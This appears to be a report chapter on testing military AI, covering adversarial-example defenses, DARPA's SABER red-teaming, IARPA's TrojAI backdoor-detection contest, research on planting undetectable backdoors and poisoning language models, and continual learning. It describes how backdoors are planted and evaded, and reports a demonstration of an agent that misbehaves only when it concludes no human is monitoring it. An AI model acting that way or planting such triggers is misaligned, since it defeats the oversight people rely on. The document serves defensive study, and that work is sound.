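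According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024, and the Pentagon requested $10 million for that year and nothing for 2025. By March 2024 DARPA had given some of the program's tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office.

### Defenses under attack

DARPA seems to have published little about how the performers' defenses scored against the targets, but Armory's public documentation gives results for simple baseline defenses. In Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, an attacker places a patch in a simulated street scene, and the baseline defense compresses each picture to blur the patch's fine detail. The score is mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed objects and false detections.

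| Detector | Attack | No attack | Attacked | Attacked, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead camera | Adversarial Patch | 0.65 | 0.05 | not available |
| Overhead camera | Robust DPatch | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Overhead camera and depth sensor | Adversarial Patch | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Street-level camera and depth sensor | Adversarial Patch | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Each test used only 20 pictures, so the small differences between the last two columns may be chance, but the drop from 0.65 to 0.05 is too large for that. Under that attack, the detector completely missed 80 percent of objects, up from 29 percent, and reported 56 nonexistent objects per picture, up from 3. A second sensor helped in the overhead scenes but did not solve the problem, even though the attacker had to deceive both sensors. In Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation*, one attack raised a speech recognizer's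 word error rate from 10 to 46 percent. With MP3 compression as a defense, the rate under attack was 53 percent.

More elaborate defenses often look effective until somebody designs an attack specifically for them. For example, an attacker who knows that a defense compresses images can search for changes that survive compression. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes attacks of this kind, called adaptive attacks, that defeated thirteen published defenses. The developers of all thirteen had tried to test them against adaptive attacks. The researchers did not choose the defenses based on how badly they failed.

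Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein made strong testing easier with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that needs no tuning. As *Auto-ART* (2026) recounts, they retested more than 50 defended models and found that the published robustness figures were often more than ten percentage points too high. Patch defenses have the same problem. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested 11 of them on 94,000 images and found that adaptive attacks could "substantially bypass" existing defenses.

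A certificate avoids this contest because it covers every attack within the threat model, including ones nobody has invented yet. An attacker can succeed only by going outside the threat model or violating one of the certificate's other assumptions.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models, published between 2018 and 2024, with ordinary ones. The table gives averages for the three benchmarks that limit how much an attack can change each pixel. Robust accuracy is accuracy under AutoAttack, and the last column compares each model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design.

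| Benchmark | Limit (levels) | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy | Accuracy lost to robust training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet | 4 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model classified 93.6 percent of unaltered pictures correctly and 75.3 percent under attack, up from 46 percent in 2017. An ordinary model gets almost nothing right under such attacks, so this one restores roughly three-quarters of the lost accuracy. That would meet GARD's second-phase DFOM target of 0.7 but not its final target of 0.95. CIFAR-10 is also an easy benchmark, on which the best ordinary model classifies 99.5 percent of unaltered pictures correctly.

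Part of the loss in accuracy seems unavoidable, because robust models have to ignore clues that are useful but easy to alter. Suppose a vehicle's outline identifies it in 90 percent of pictures, while a faint texture difference of two brightness levels identifies it in all of them. An ordinary classifier can use the texture and be right every time. But an attacker who can change each pixel by two levels can make a truck's texture look like a bus's, so a robust classifier has to rely on the outline and is right only 90 percent of the time. Other parts of the loss may shrink with larger models and more data. MixedNUTS, which combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, has one of the smallest gaps in Bunzel's comparison.

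Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the enemy attacks. If the best ordinary CIFAR-10 model is always wrong under attack, the most robust one makes fewer errors overall when the enemy attacks more than about 7 percent of the images. Below that, the ordinary model does better on average, though an enemy would presumably save its attacks for the images that matter most.

### The dispute over small changes

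Critics of this research say that it defends against the wrong attacker. If no person looks at the picture before the system acts, an enemy has no reason to keep a change invisible to people, and can use paint, netting, decoys or a large printed patch. The enemy may also be unable to alter individual pixels precisely, because that generally requires access to the data after the camera has recorded it. An enemy with that kind of access to a weapon could probably do more damage in other ways.

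DARPA partly agreed from the start. In GARD's solicitation, it called adversarial training powerful but noted that it protects only against changes measured in one predetermined way, and that other attacks still get through. Later tests support this. *Auto-ART* describes a benchmark that ran nine kinds of attack, at 20 strengths, on 16 defended models. When only the most successful attack counted, the models did worse than random guessing. This is a harsh measure, but a real attacker would also use whichever attack works best.

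Mądry and colleagues defended studying small changes as "an important stepping stone" toward full resistance. A precise set of attacks lets researchers compare defenses and prove things about them, which they can't do for "anything an enemy might try". Any broader guarantee that includes small changes also requires resistance to them. If changing each pixel by one level can make a classifier label a truck as a bus, the classifier can't be guaranteed to resist every change a person would overlook.

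The second argument has a gap, because a guarantee against printed patches doesn't have to cover tiny changes all over the picture. Resistance to such changes is neither necessary nor sufficient against an enemy who can only place patches. The first argument is stronger, because the method has carried over to other threats. *PatchGuard* (2020) certifies predictions against any patch up to a given size. It uses a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the picture, so a patch can corrupt only a few features, and then masks the suspicious ones. The proof holds whatever is printed on the patch. Nobody has a comparable definition of "any camouflage" or "any decoy".

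### SABER: attacks on real vehicles

DARPA's follow-on program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), looks for weaknesses in complete systems instead of proving their absence. DARPA opened it in March 2025 under Army Lt. Col. Nathaniel Bastian, the program manager. Researchers had tricked AI systems, but mostly in laboratories where they controlled the data, according to DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025). Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How vulnerable is battlefield artificial intelligence (AI) to cyber and electronic warfare* (2025) reported that no established way existed to assess deployed military AI. The attacks of interest include poisoned training data, physical patches and theft of the model.

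SABER reverses two of GARD's restrictions, since it tests systems meant for military use and pays people to attack them. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes a single red team made up of the groups selected for the program, including specialists in conventional hacking. The team's targets include an off-road vehicle with cameras and lidar (a laser range sensor) and a drone with color and thermal cameras. The team has to consider several sensors at once, and DARPA varies how much the team knows about each system to measure how much that knowledge helps an attacker.

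A successful attack on one of these vehicles would be strong evidence that the weakness exists outside the laboratory. If the attack failed, the result would be harder to interpret, because an enemy might have more time or use a method that the team did not try.

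## The TrojAI program and the search for hidden backdoors

The attacks that GARD studied exploit weaknesses a network already has, but an attacker who gets access to a network before its buyer does can add a new one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives the example of a traffic-sign classifier whose training data include a few extra stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled as a speed limit sign. The trained classifier reads ordinary stop signs correctly but mistakes any stop sign with a yellow square for a speed limit sign. This is a backdoor, or trojan, and the yellow square is its trigger. Triggers can also be ordinary objects. IARPA (2024) describes a classifier that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues, which an adversary could train to make an exception for people wearing a particular patch.

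Ordinary testing misses a backdoor because the model behaves normally on every input without the trigger. Suppose the vehicle detector ignores any truck with a certain symbol on its roof. None of the 3,000 test pictures shows the symbol, so the detector passes, and the 0.1 percent bound on its failure rate is correct for the tested conditions. The enemy then paints the symbol on every truck. Searching for triggers at random hardly helps. A trigger of five words from a vocabulary of 30,000 is one of about $2 \times 10^{22}$ sequences, which would take hundreds of millions of years to test at a million a second.

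### A contest with 19,264 models

IARPA's TrojAI program, which began work in 2020, tested whether software could find a backdoor by inspecting the model itself. It assumed that a buyer has the finished network and all its weights but can't see how the supplier trained it. The evaluators trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The models ranged in size from a few layers to 9 billion parameters.

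In each round, NIST released some models, labeled to show which had backdoors, so that teams could develop a detector. It kept the other models on its own server. Teams submitted their detectors as software packages, and NIST ran each package once per hidden model on a machine without a network connection, then posted the score publicly. This stopped teams from inspecting the test models themselves. Teams outside the program could also enter. The rounds began with image classifiers in 2020 and went on to text classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors and game-playing agents, with large language models in 2024.

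A detector outputs a probability that a model is trojaned. NIST first scored these outputs by cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the detector assigned to the correct answer. Always answering 50 percent scores 0.69, and the early target was half that. Confident mistakes are penalized heavily, and a detector that assigns only 1 percent to the correct answer scores 4.6 on that model. In the August 2020 round, one team scored 6.19, far worse than guessing, even though its detector ranked the models better than chance.

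Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, which improved their scores without making their detectors better at finding trojans. The program therefore switched its main measure to the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Reconstructing the trigger

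One family of detectors attempts to reconstruct the trigger that a backdoor would use. The basic method for image classifiers predates TrojAI.

1. Pick a label $t$ that an attacker might want, and collect some clean pictures $x_i$ of other things.
2. Lay the same adjustable patch over every picture. A mask $m$ sets where the patch covers the picture, and a pattern $p$ sets its colors.
3. Use gradients to adjust the patch until the classifier answers $t$, while keeping the patch small:

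$$\min_{m,p}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f((1-m)\odot x_i + m\odot p),\, t\big) + \lambda \lVert m\rVert_1.$$

Here $L$ is the loss for any answer other than $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for size.

4. Repeat for every label. If one label needs a much smaller patch than the others, the classifier probably has a backdoor.

Existing scanners took about 50 hours to search for backdoors in a single object detector, a model that finds several things in one picture, but the contest allowed only ten minutes. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the scan time to a few hundred seconds by concentrating on the most promising boxes and labels.

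False alarms were a harder problem, because an optimized patch can also fool a network that nobody has tampered with, much like the adversarial examples in GARD. In tests on the image classifiers of September 2022, the small patches that evaluators optimized against clean models worked less reliably than planted triggers, which worked almost every time. That difference helps a detector only if the attacker wanted a trigger that almost always works.

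Text requires a different method because words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can. The Purdue team's detector PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, adjusts the weights using gradients, and then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words with the most weight.

For language models, the same group searched for the planted response instead of the trigger. A model that has learned to give one fixed sentence tends to complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. Their detector, BAIT, tries every possible first word and looks for a continuation that the model produces with unusually high confidence. The method requires the planted response to be a fixed sentence.

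### Classification from the weights

The other family never runs the suspect model. It relies on planted behavior leaving a statistical trace in the weights. For example, a classifier with a backdoor must accept almost any picture as the target label if the trigger is present, and this can make the weights leading to that label unusually large. A typical detector works like this:

1. Take many models that are known to be clean or trojaned.
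2. Summarize the weights of each layer in numbers such as the mean, the largest value and the singular values, which describe how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions.
3. Train an ordinary classifier to tell the two groups apart from these numbers.
4. Compute the same numbers for the suspect model and let the classifier judge it.

One complication is that reordering the neurons in a layer does not change what the network does, so the same weight may be in different places in two equivalent networks. Sorting the weights by size removes this difference. On small digit classifiers trained from different random starting points, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87.

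Weight analysis is fast. A detector from the International Computer Science Institute took about ten minutes to analyze an entire round of malware models. But the method needs examples of trojaned models similar to the one being tested, which a real buyer may not have. It also flags a model as suspicious without identifying a trigger that anyone could check.

### Results by round

The table gives the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each family in ten of the rounds. A dash means they list none.

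| Round | Test models | Trigger reconstruction | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 | – |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 | – |
| Sentiment classifiers, March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 | – |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 | – |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
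| Object detectors, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 240 | – | 0.97 |
| Botnet traffic detectors, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 | – |

A team called IceTorch did even better in the first round, scoring 0.97 on another set of hidden models, according to the announcement *TrojAI Round 1 Completion*. These are strong results for a problem on which ordinary testing fails. Both families did worst on the botnet traffic detectors. Weight analysis also did much worse on the 2023 object detectors than on the 2022 ones, which used less varied data and designs.

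The perfect score on language models comes from only 12 models. If six were trojaned, a random ranking would separate them perfectly from the clean ones once in 924 tries, so the detectors clearly had some skill. But with no false alarms on only six clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### Unfamiliar models and weaker triggers

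NIST warned on its leaderboard that the scores did not indicate "general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality." The evaluators tested this by taking detectors from three of the early image rounds and running them on models from the other two. A detector that the University of California, San Diego, built for the third round did well on that round but poorly on the second and fourth. None of the Purdue team's third-round detectors worked well on the fourth round. Its fourth-round detectors did well on the second round and reasonably well on the third, perhaps because the team had seen more kinds of model by then. Moving from images to text took substantial new work.

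Some methods transferred well between closely related tasks. SRI International's detector for game-playing agents measures how strongly each part of the scene affects an agent's choices. It had an AUC of 0.99 on agents that had to avoid lava and, without tuning, 0.98 on a version of the task with a randomized layout.

Weaker backdoors were a more revealing test of the detectors. An attacker may accept a trigger that works only some of the time, for instance if the model will see it often. The evaluators ran the existing detectors on some models they had trained, whose triggers worked too rarely for the official rounds. On the question-answering models of 2023, the median detector lost less than 0.05 of AUC. On language models, four detectors that had scored 1.00 performed much less consistently, and the worst fell to roughly random guessing. The sample was again small, with 12 weakly trojaned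 models, but it shows how much a perfect score can depend on the attacker's choices.

### What an alarm is worth

Suppose a detector flags 90 percent of trojaned models and 10 percent of clean ones. If its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUC is about 0.96, which few entries in the table exceed. In a TrojAI test set, where half the models are trojaned, nine in ten of the models it flags would be trojaned.

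A buyer's models are probably not half trojaned. Out of 10,000 models, let 100 have a backdoor. The detector flags 90 of these, and also 990 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged models are trojaned:

$$\Pr(\text{trojaned} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 8\%.$$

The detector is still useful because a model that passes has about a 0.1 percent chance of being trojaned, down from 1 percent. If replacements are cheap, a buyer can reject every model it flags, about 11 percent of the total, but rejecting a model that took a year to build is harder to accept.

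For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9 percent. Confirming a rate that low takes roughly 330 clean models without a false alarm, and the largest TrojAI test set had 504 models, about half of them clean. Counting only models that a second detector with the same error rates also flags would raise the share of correct flags from 8 to 45 percent if the two detectors made independent mistakes, but a natural weak spot in a clean model may well fool both. Reconstruction has an advantage because a tester can try out the trigger it proposes.

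Nobody knows what share of models are trojaned. Reese and colleagues report that scans of public model repositories found no coordinated attacks, and that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild." If only one model in 10,000 were trojaned, fewer than one in a thousand flagged models would actually be trojaned.

### Backdoors that nobody can find efficiently

TrojAI tested detectors on backdoors that its own evaluators had planted. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that there are some backdoors no practical detector can find. The paper's two main results rest on different assumptions.

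The first result concerns testers who can only run the model. An attacker can make a second version of any classifier with a backdoor that any input can trigger after a slight change, which only the holder of a secret key can compute. An efficient algorithm that can only query the two versions has a negligible chance of finding an input on which they differ. Finding one would amount to forging a digital signature, so the proof assumes that secure signatures exist, as most of internet security does. However, someone who reads the network's code might notice what was added.

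The second result covers testers who can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a simple kind of network in which the first layer is random and training adjusts only the last. The attacker tampers with the random numbers, and no efficient algorithm can tell the resulting network from an untampered one, assuming that a certain problem related to lattices is hard to solve. Lattices are mathematical structures behind much of the newer cryptography meant to resist quantum computers.

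The theorem means that no efficient scanner can be guaranteed to find every backdoor. It doesn't imply that typical backdoors are hard to find, and TrojAI's results suggest that many are not. The second result doesn't cover deep networks trained in the usual way. Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks in 2024, but only where the supplier scrambles the network with a powerful form of cryptographic obfuscation. Both methods require the attacker to control the construction of the model, so someone who can only slip bad examples into the training data can't use them.

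A defender can still, in principle, remove backdoors without finding them by cleaning every model. Ordinary retraining isn't enough against the strongest attacker, since Goldwasser and colleagues also showed how to make a network that further training by gradient descent leaves unchanged. But they proved that averaging a model's answers over noisy copies of an input can neutralize small triggers if the correct answer varies smoothly with the input. A 2024 follow-up by Goldwasser and others proved that removal without detection is possible for some simple mathematical classes of task, though nobody has shown that these include recognizing trucks.

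TrojAI took up removing backdoors in its last year. For image classifiers, SRI trained a second network to correct the suspect model's internal activity. Triggers then worked 7 percent of the time, and the models kept at least 96 percent accuracy on clean pictures. Backdoors in language models were much harder to remove. On the leaderboard in late December 2024, the best-scoring entry left triggers working 66 percent of the time. Another entry reduced this to 41 percent, but its cleaned models scored about 25 percent on a four-choice knowledge test, which is no better than guessing.

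### Large language models after TrojAI

The final report calls language models an unsolved security problem, despite the perfect scores of 2024. The models in those tests were small by current standards, and the trojaned ones answered a fixed trigger with a fixed sentence. In 2025 Keltin Grimes and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who also worked on TrojAI's evaluation, planted backdoors that respond to a whole topic, however the user words it. A backdoor can also change a model's behavior, for example by making it write insecure code, so there may be no particular sentence for a detector like BAIT to reconstruct.

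Planting a backdoor may also take less access than TrojAI assumed. In October 2025, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to give a language model a simple backdoor that made it produce gibberish. The number was about the same for models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters, although the larger models trained on more than 20 times as much text. If this holds for more harmful behavior, a supplier that trains on text from the open web could deliver a trojaned model without knowing it.

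Detection has improved as well. A scanner that Microsoft researchers described in February 2026 exploits language models' tendency to memorize poisoned examples. It gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then checks which fragments change the model's internal activity in a characteristic way. It recovered working triggers from several kinds of model without knowing the trigger or its effect in advance. SRI had earned a perfect score in TrojAI's 2024 round with a related measure of memorization. Both methods should work better when the trigger is a specific string of text than when it is a topic or a situation.

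For models that act as agents, backdoors triggered by a situation are the more worrying kind. Reese and colleagues describe a demonstration in which an agent first judged whether a human was monitoring it, and misbehaved only if it concluded that nobody was. TrojAI's evaluators also tried to get simple game-playing agents to develop similar behavior through training alone, without an attacker. They didn't succeed, but they found the behavior easy to plant.

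## Assurance for systems that keep learning

The proofs, test records and backdoor scans described so far concern a model with fixed weights. Suppose the vehicle detector has passed its 3,000 trials on desert roads, and its makers then train it for another day on pictures of snow. Nearly every weight is now slightly different, so the test record is for the old detector. The new one may well be just as good on desert roads, but nobody has shown that its failure rate there is below 0.1 percent. A formal certificate for the old detector no longer applies either, because it holds only for one particular set of weights.

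This would matter less if training on new data only added skills. Often it also removes old ones.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A network uses the same weights for everything it has learned. If it learns from desert pictures and then trains only on snow pictures, training changes whichever weights reduce errors on snow, including some it needs for desert pictures. The training loss measures only the errors on snow, so it doesn't reflect this damage. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when a network abruptly loses an earlier skill. Mixing old pictures with new ones prevents this, but developers must then store and replay data from every earlier task.

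A well-known remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), came from outside DARPA's programs. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, developed it at DeepMind. Their network trains on the new task B alone, with a penalty for moving its weights away from the values $\theta^*$ that they had after the old task A:

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2.$$

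$L_B$ is the loss on the new task, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters. $F_i$, the Fisher information for weight $i$, estimates how sharply the old task's loss rises when that weight changes. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, more strongly for weights that matter more to the old task.

For example, a network has two weights, both equal to 1 after the old task, with $F_1 = 10$, $F_2 = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 1$. The loss on the new task is $(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 4)^2$, so the weights should add up to 4. The table compares ordinary training, springs of equal stiffness (the average of $F_1$ and $F_2$) and EWC.

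| Method | Final weights | Rise in old task's loss | New task's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.00 and 2.00 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Equal springs | 1.44 and 1.44 | 0.99 | 1.25 |
| EWC | 1.02 and 2.89 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

EWC almost entirely changes the weight that the old task hardly uses. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw the same pattern with handwritten digits, when they scrambled the pixels in a different fixed order for each task. Holding every weight equally left the network too little freedom to learn the second task, while EWC let it learn a long series of tasks with only a modest rise in errors. On sets of ten Atari games, an agent with ordinary training never learned to play more than one game, while one with EWC learned several. A replication under the same title by Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) confirmed that EWC greatly reduces forgetting but slightly slows learning on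 new tasks.

The $F_i$ describe the old task's loss only near the old weights, and they treat each weight separately. The penalty discourages forgetting but sets no upper limit on it, so a developer who uses EWC still has to retest the old task.

### Lifelong Learning Machines

DARPA announced its four-year Lifelong Learning Machines program (L2M) in March 2017. In DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017), program manager Hava Siegelmann complained that extending a system to a new situation meant taking it out of service and retraining it, which was "just not scalable". L2M's goal was to build systems that learn while they work, within "a predetermined set of limits that the system cannot override." One technical area was to develop these systems and ways to monitor them, limit how far they adapt, and intervene. The other was to study how animals learn.

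DARPA's *Researchers Selected to Develop Novel Approaches to Lifelong Machine Learning* (2018) introduced the program's teams in May 2018. One at the University of California, Irvine, studied how the brain divides memory between the hippocampus and cortex, and another at Tufts University studied regeneration in animals such as salamanders. By March 2019 the program supported 30 groups, according to DARPA's *Progress on Lifelong Learning Machines Shows Potential for Bio-Inspired Algorithms* (2019). One of them, at the University of Southern California, had built a robotic limb with tendons that learned a walking task after five minutes of random movement.

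In the second phase, five groups built complete systems, each for a different simulator. A household robot and a StarCraft player have no score in common, so the program needed metrics that compare each system with its own earlier performance or with a specialist at the same task. *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (Baker, New et al., 2023) describes the five metrics the program chose. In each simulated "lifetime", a system alternates between learning one task and being tested on all of them, with its weights frozen during the tests.

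Suppose a drone learns to recognize trucks and then boats, with these test scores:

| | Trucks | Boats |
|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 10% | 10% |
| After learning trucks | 80% | 20% |
| After learning boats | 72% | 75% |

- Performance maintenance is the average change in a task's score since the system last trained on it. For trucks it is 72 − 80 = −8. A negative value means forgetting.
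- Backward transfer is the ratio of an old task's scores after and before the system learns a new one, here 72/80 = 0.9. Above 1, the new task has helped the old one.
- Forward transfer is the same ratio for a task the system hasn't trained on yet. Learning trucks doubled the score on boats, so it is 20/10 = 2.
- Relative performance compares the system's scores during learning with those of a single-task expert, a copy that trains on one task only. If the drone averages 55 percent while learning boats and the expert averages 50, the value is 1.1.
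- Sample efficiency also takes account of speed. If the drone peaks at 75 percent after 400 examples and the expert at 80 percent after 600, the value is (75/80) × (600/400), or about 1.4.

The last two examples cover only boats, whereas the program averages over tasks. Large values of forward transfer can be misleading. If a system's success rate rises from 1 to 10 percent, its forward transfer is 10, although it still fails nine times in ten.

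### Results from five simulators

The table gives average results for one late version of each group's system.

| Group and task | Maintenance | Forward | Backward | Relative performance | Sample efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Pennsylvania: finding objects in homes | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Teledyne: recognizing objects from a drone | 0.6 | 11.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
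| HRL Laboratories: driving | −0.2 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| Argonne National Laboratory: exploration | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| SRI International: StarCraft II | −3.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 16.2 |

Most of these systems learned faster than a specialist. The maintenance score of Pennsylvania's system improved over the program from −60 in an early evaluation to −14 and finally to 4.4.

Forgetting was the most persistent problem. Baker and colleagues tested 18 configurations, including early versions and variants with parts removed or altered. Thirteen met the program's threshold for forward transfer, but only 3 met it for performance maintenance. That comparison is a little unfair, because the maintenance test required a statistically significant improvement on old tasks, so a system that kept its skills exactly would have failed. But average performance maintenance was negative in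 13 of the 18, meaning that performance on old tasks fell on average.

Stronger protection against forgetting did not always help. HRL's system used a penalty with the same purpose as EWC's. When the tasks alternated in short blocks, HRL cut the penalty's stiffness to a tenth, and maintenance rose from −2.7 to 0.3, but sample efficiency fell by half. HRL had predicted the improvement in maintenance, reasoning that a strong penalty would preserve half-learned skills and interfere with later practice.

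The program also tried to measure how quickly a system regains a lost skill, but dropped the metric partly because some systems never recovered sufficiently. None of the five remaining metrics shows whether a system stayed within preset limits, although DARPA had announced such limits as part of the goal. In DARPA's workshop slides, *New Opportunities for Lifelong Learning Machines* (2021), HRL listed a separate measure of safe adaptation but gave no result for it.

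A guarantee for a system that keeps learning would have to cover the order of its experiences as well as its inputs. HRL's six driving tasks can come in 720 orders, and HRL ran 33 lifetimes with one long block per task. Even if none of the 33 had ended in a serious failure, the true rate of such failures could still be as high as 9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. In the field, an enemy would also influence what the system experiences.

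### SAIL-ON and noticing that the world has changed

A system may have to notice change before it can adapt to it. A sister program, Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), worked on this problem from 2019 to 2023. Its 2019 solicitation, of the same name, defined novelty as a situation that violates assumptions about agents, the environment or their interactions. GovCIO Media's *DOD Wants Third-Wave AI Tech* reported an example from the program manager, Ted Senator, in which the rules of chess change in the middle of a game. The board might grow, or rooks might start to move like bishops.

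Ten teams built agents and six built tests, with a firewall between them so that no agent's designers could prepare for a particular surprise (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025, *Introduction to open-world AI*). The test domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds, image recognition and a military domain. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (Chadwick, Chao and colleagues, 2023) describes how Navy researchers worked out what each type of novelty would look like in military settings.

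Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, report the independent evaluation of an agent that did best on most measures in Monopoly. In each trial it played 100 games against three standard opponents, and the evaluators changed something at an unannounced point. A detection counted only if the agent had raised no false alarm before the change. The table shows three of the nine kinds of change.

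| Change | Correctly detected | Games won afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76% |
| Values such as rents (easy) | 90% | 70% |
| Position or color group of properties (hard) | 32% | 82% |
| New kinds of object or action (hard) | 48% | 29% |

The agent detected only a third of the hard changes to the board, yet it won more often than before, partly because of its design. It looked one move ahead and valued each position with a formula that took rents, dice odds and similar quantities as inputs, so when it observed a new value it could update the formula and keep playing. When the change introduced new kinds of object or action, the agent detected it more often but won only 29 percent of games, just above the 25 percent expected of four equal players. The best rival detected these changes half as often but won 43 percent of games.

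Holder and colleagues also concluded from the whole program that how well an agent copes with novelty does not depend directly on how accurately it detects it. Working out what kind of change had occurred didn't help the agents much either. Gamage, Pinto and colleagues (2023) found in *NovPhy* that people were still far better than the agents at a version of Angry Birds with altered physics and rules, and that people usually adapted faster. These agents are old by the standards of 2026, so their scores may be a poor guide to what current models would notice. Still, the results are a warning against any safety plan in which a system keeps learning and an alarm tells people when to step in.

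### Freezing, retesting, limits and monitoring

The simplest way to keep evidence valid is to freeze the weights, so that the system in use is the one that passed the test. But a frozen system can't adapt, and the gap between the test conditions and real conditions tends to grow.

Developers can instead retest after each update. HRL's slides describe this as current practice for self-driving vehicles. The vehicle logs surprising events, engineers retrain the model and check all its core capabilities, and the update arrives several weeks later. HRL called this process "unacceptable" because of the delay and the amount of data required. Repeated testing also increases the chance that a bad version will pass at some point. If each monthly update must pass a test that a bad version passes 5 percent of the time, the chance that at least one of 12 bad versions passes is 46 percent. To keep the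 risk for the whole year at 5 percent, testers need about 5,500 trials without a failure per update instead of 3,000.

A comparison of the old and new versions can save some of this work, because the new one can only make a new error where their answers differ:

$$R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{old}} + \Pr[f_{\text{new}}(x) \ne f_{\text{old}}(x)].$$

Counting disagreements doesn't require labels, so testers can use every picture they have. If the two detectors disagree on 0.5 percent of desert pictures, the bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to about 0.6 percent. This is useful for a small update, but a model trained from scratch may disagree with its predecessor too often for the bound to be useful.

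Another option is to approve a range of changes in advance. A limit on how far the weights may move is easy to enforce but hard to interpret. In the EWC example, moving one weight by 1 raises the old task's loss by 5, while moving the other by 1 raises it by 0.05. Limits on behavior are more promising. For example, the proof for a verified backup controller remains valid however much the learned controller changes, though it covers only properties that engineers can specify.

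Monitoring can catch problems that the tests missed, but it can be slow. If an update raises the failure rate per mission from 0.1 to 1 percent, there is an even chance that the next 69 missions will all succeed.

The Pentagon's written rules rely mainly on retesting and monitoring, both of which the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires. The directive also allows a loose form of advance approval, because a weapon that changes within the bounds of its senior review doesn't need a new one. CDAO's slides *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* warn that testing "cannot stop at deployment" and recommend building it into the software that retrains models, so that every new version goes through the test plan automatically. They also advise testers to save some data for later, because the first split between training and test data will almost certainly be wrong.

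These rules suit a model that engineers retrain at a base much better than one that learns during a mission. Four of the five L2M groups used reinforcement learning, which the Pentagon's 2024 manual for operational testing does not cover. Replacing whole models is a more immediate problem. The 2026 goal is to deploy new commercial models within 30 days of release. Running 3,000 trials in that time would mean 100 a day, and the previous model's record would help little.

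### Agents that learn without changing their weights

Some AI agents learn from experience by keeping notes, which they reread when a similar task comes up. Researchers have applied the older metrics to such agents. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) presents a benchmark that measures forward transfer by comparing an agent's score on a new task with that of an agent without experience, and backward transfer by checking whether new tasks have changed the agent's scores on old ones.

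An agent with a memory can keep changing after its weights are frozen. Testing it with an empty memory gives evidence about how it behaves when first deployed, but after a month of notes it may act differently on the same request. A false note, or one planted by an enemy, can affect every later task that retrieves it. Testers could treat the memory as part of the input and sample from realistic memories, but these are at least as hard to anticipate as wartime images. They could also copy the memory at intervals and retest the agent with it, as they would after a weight update.

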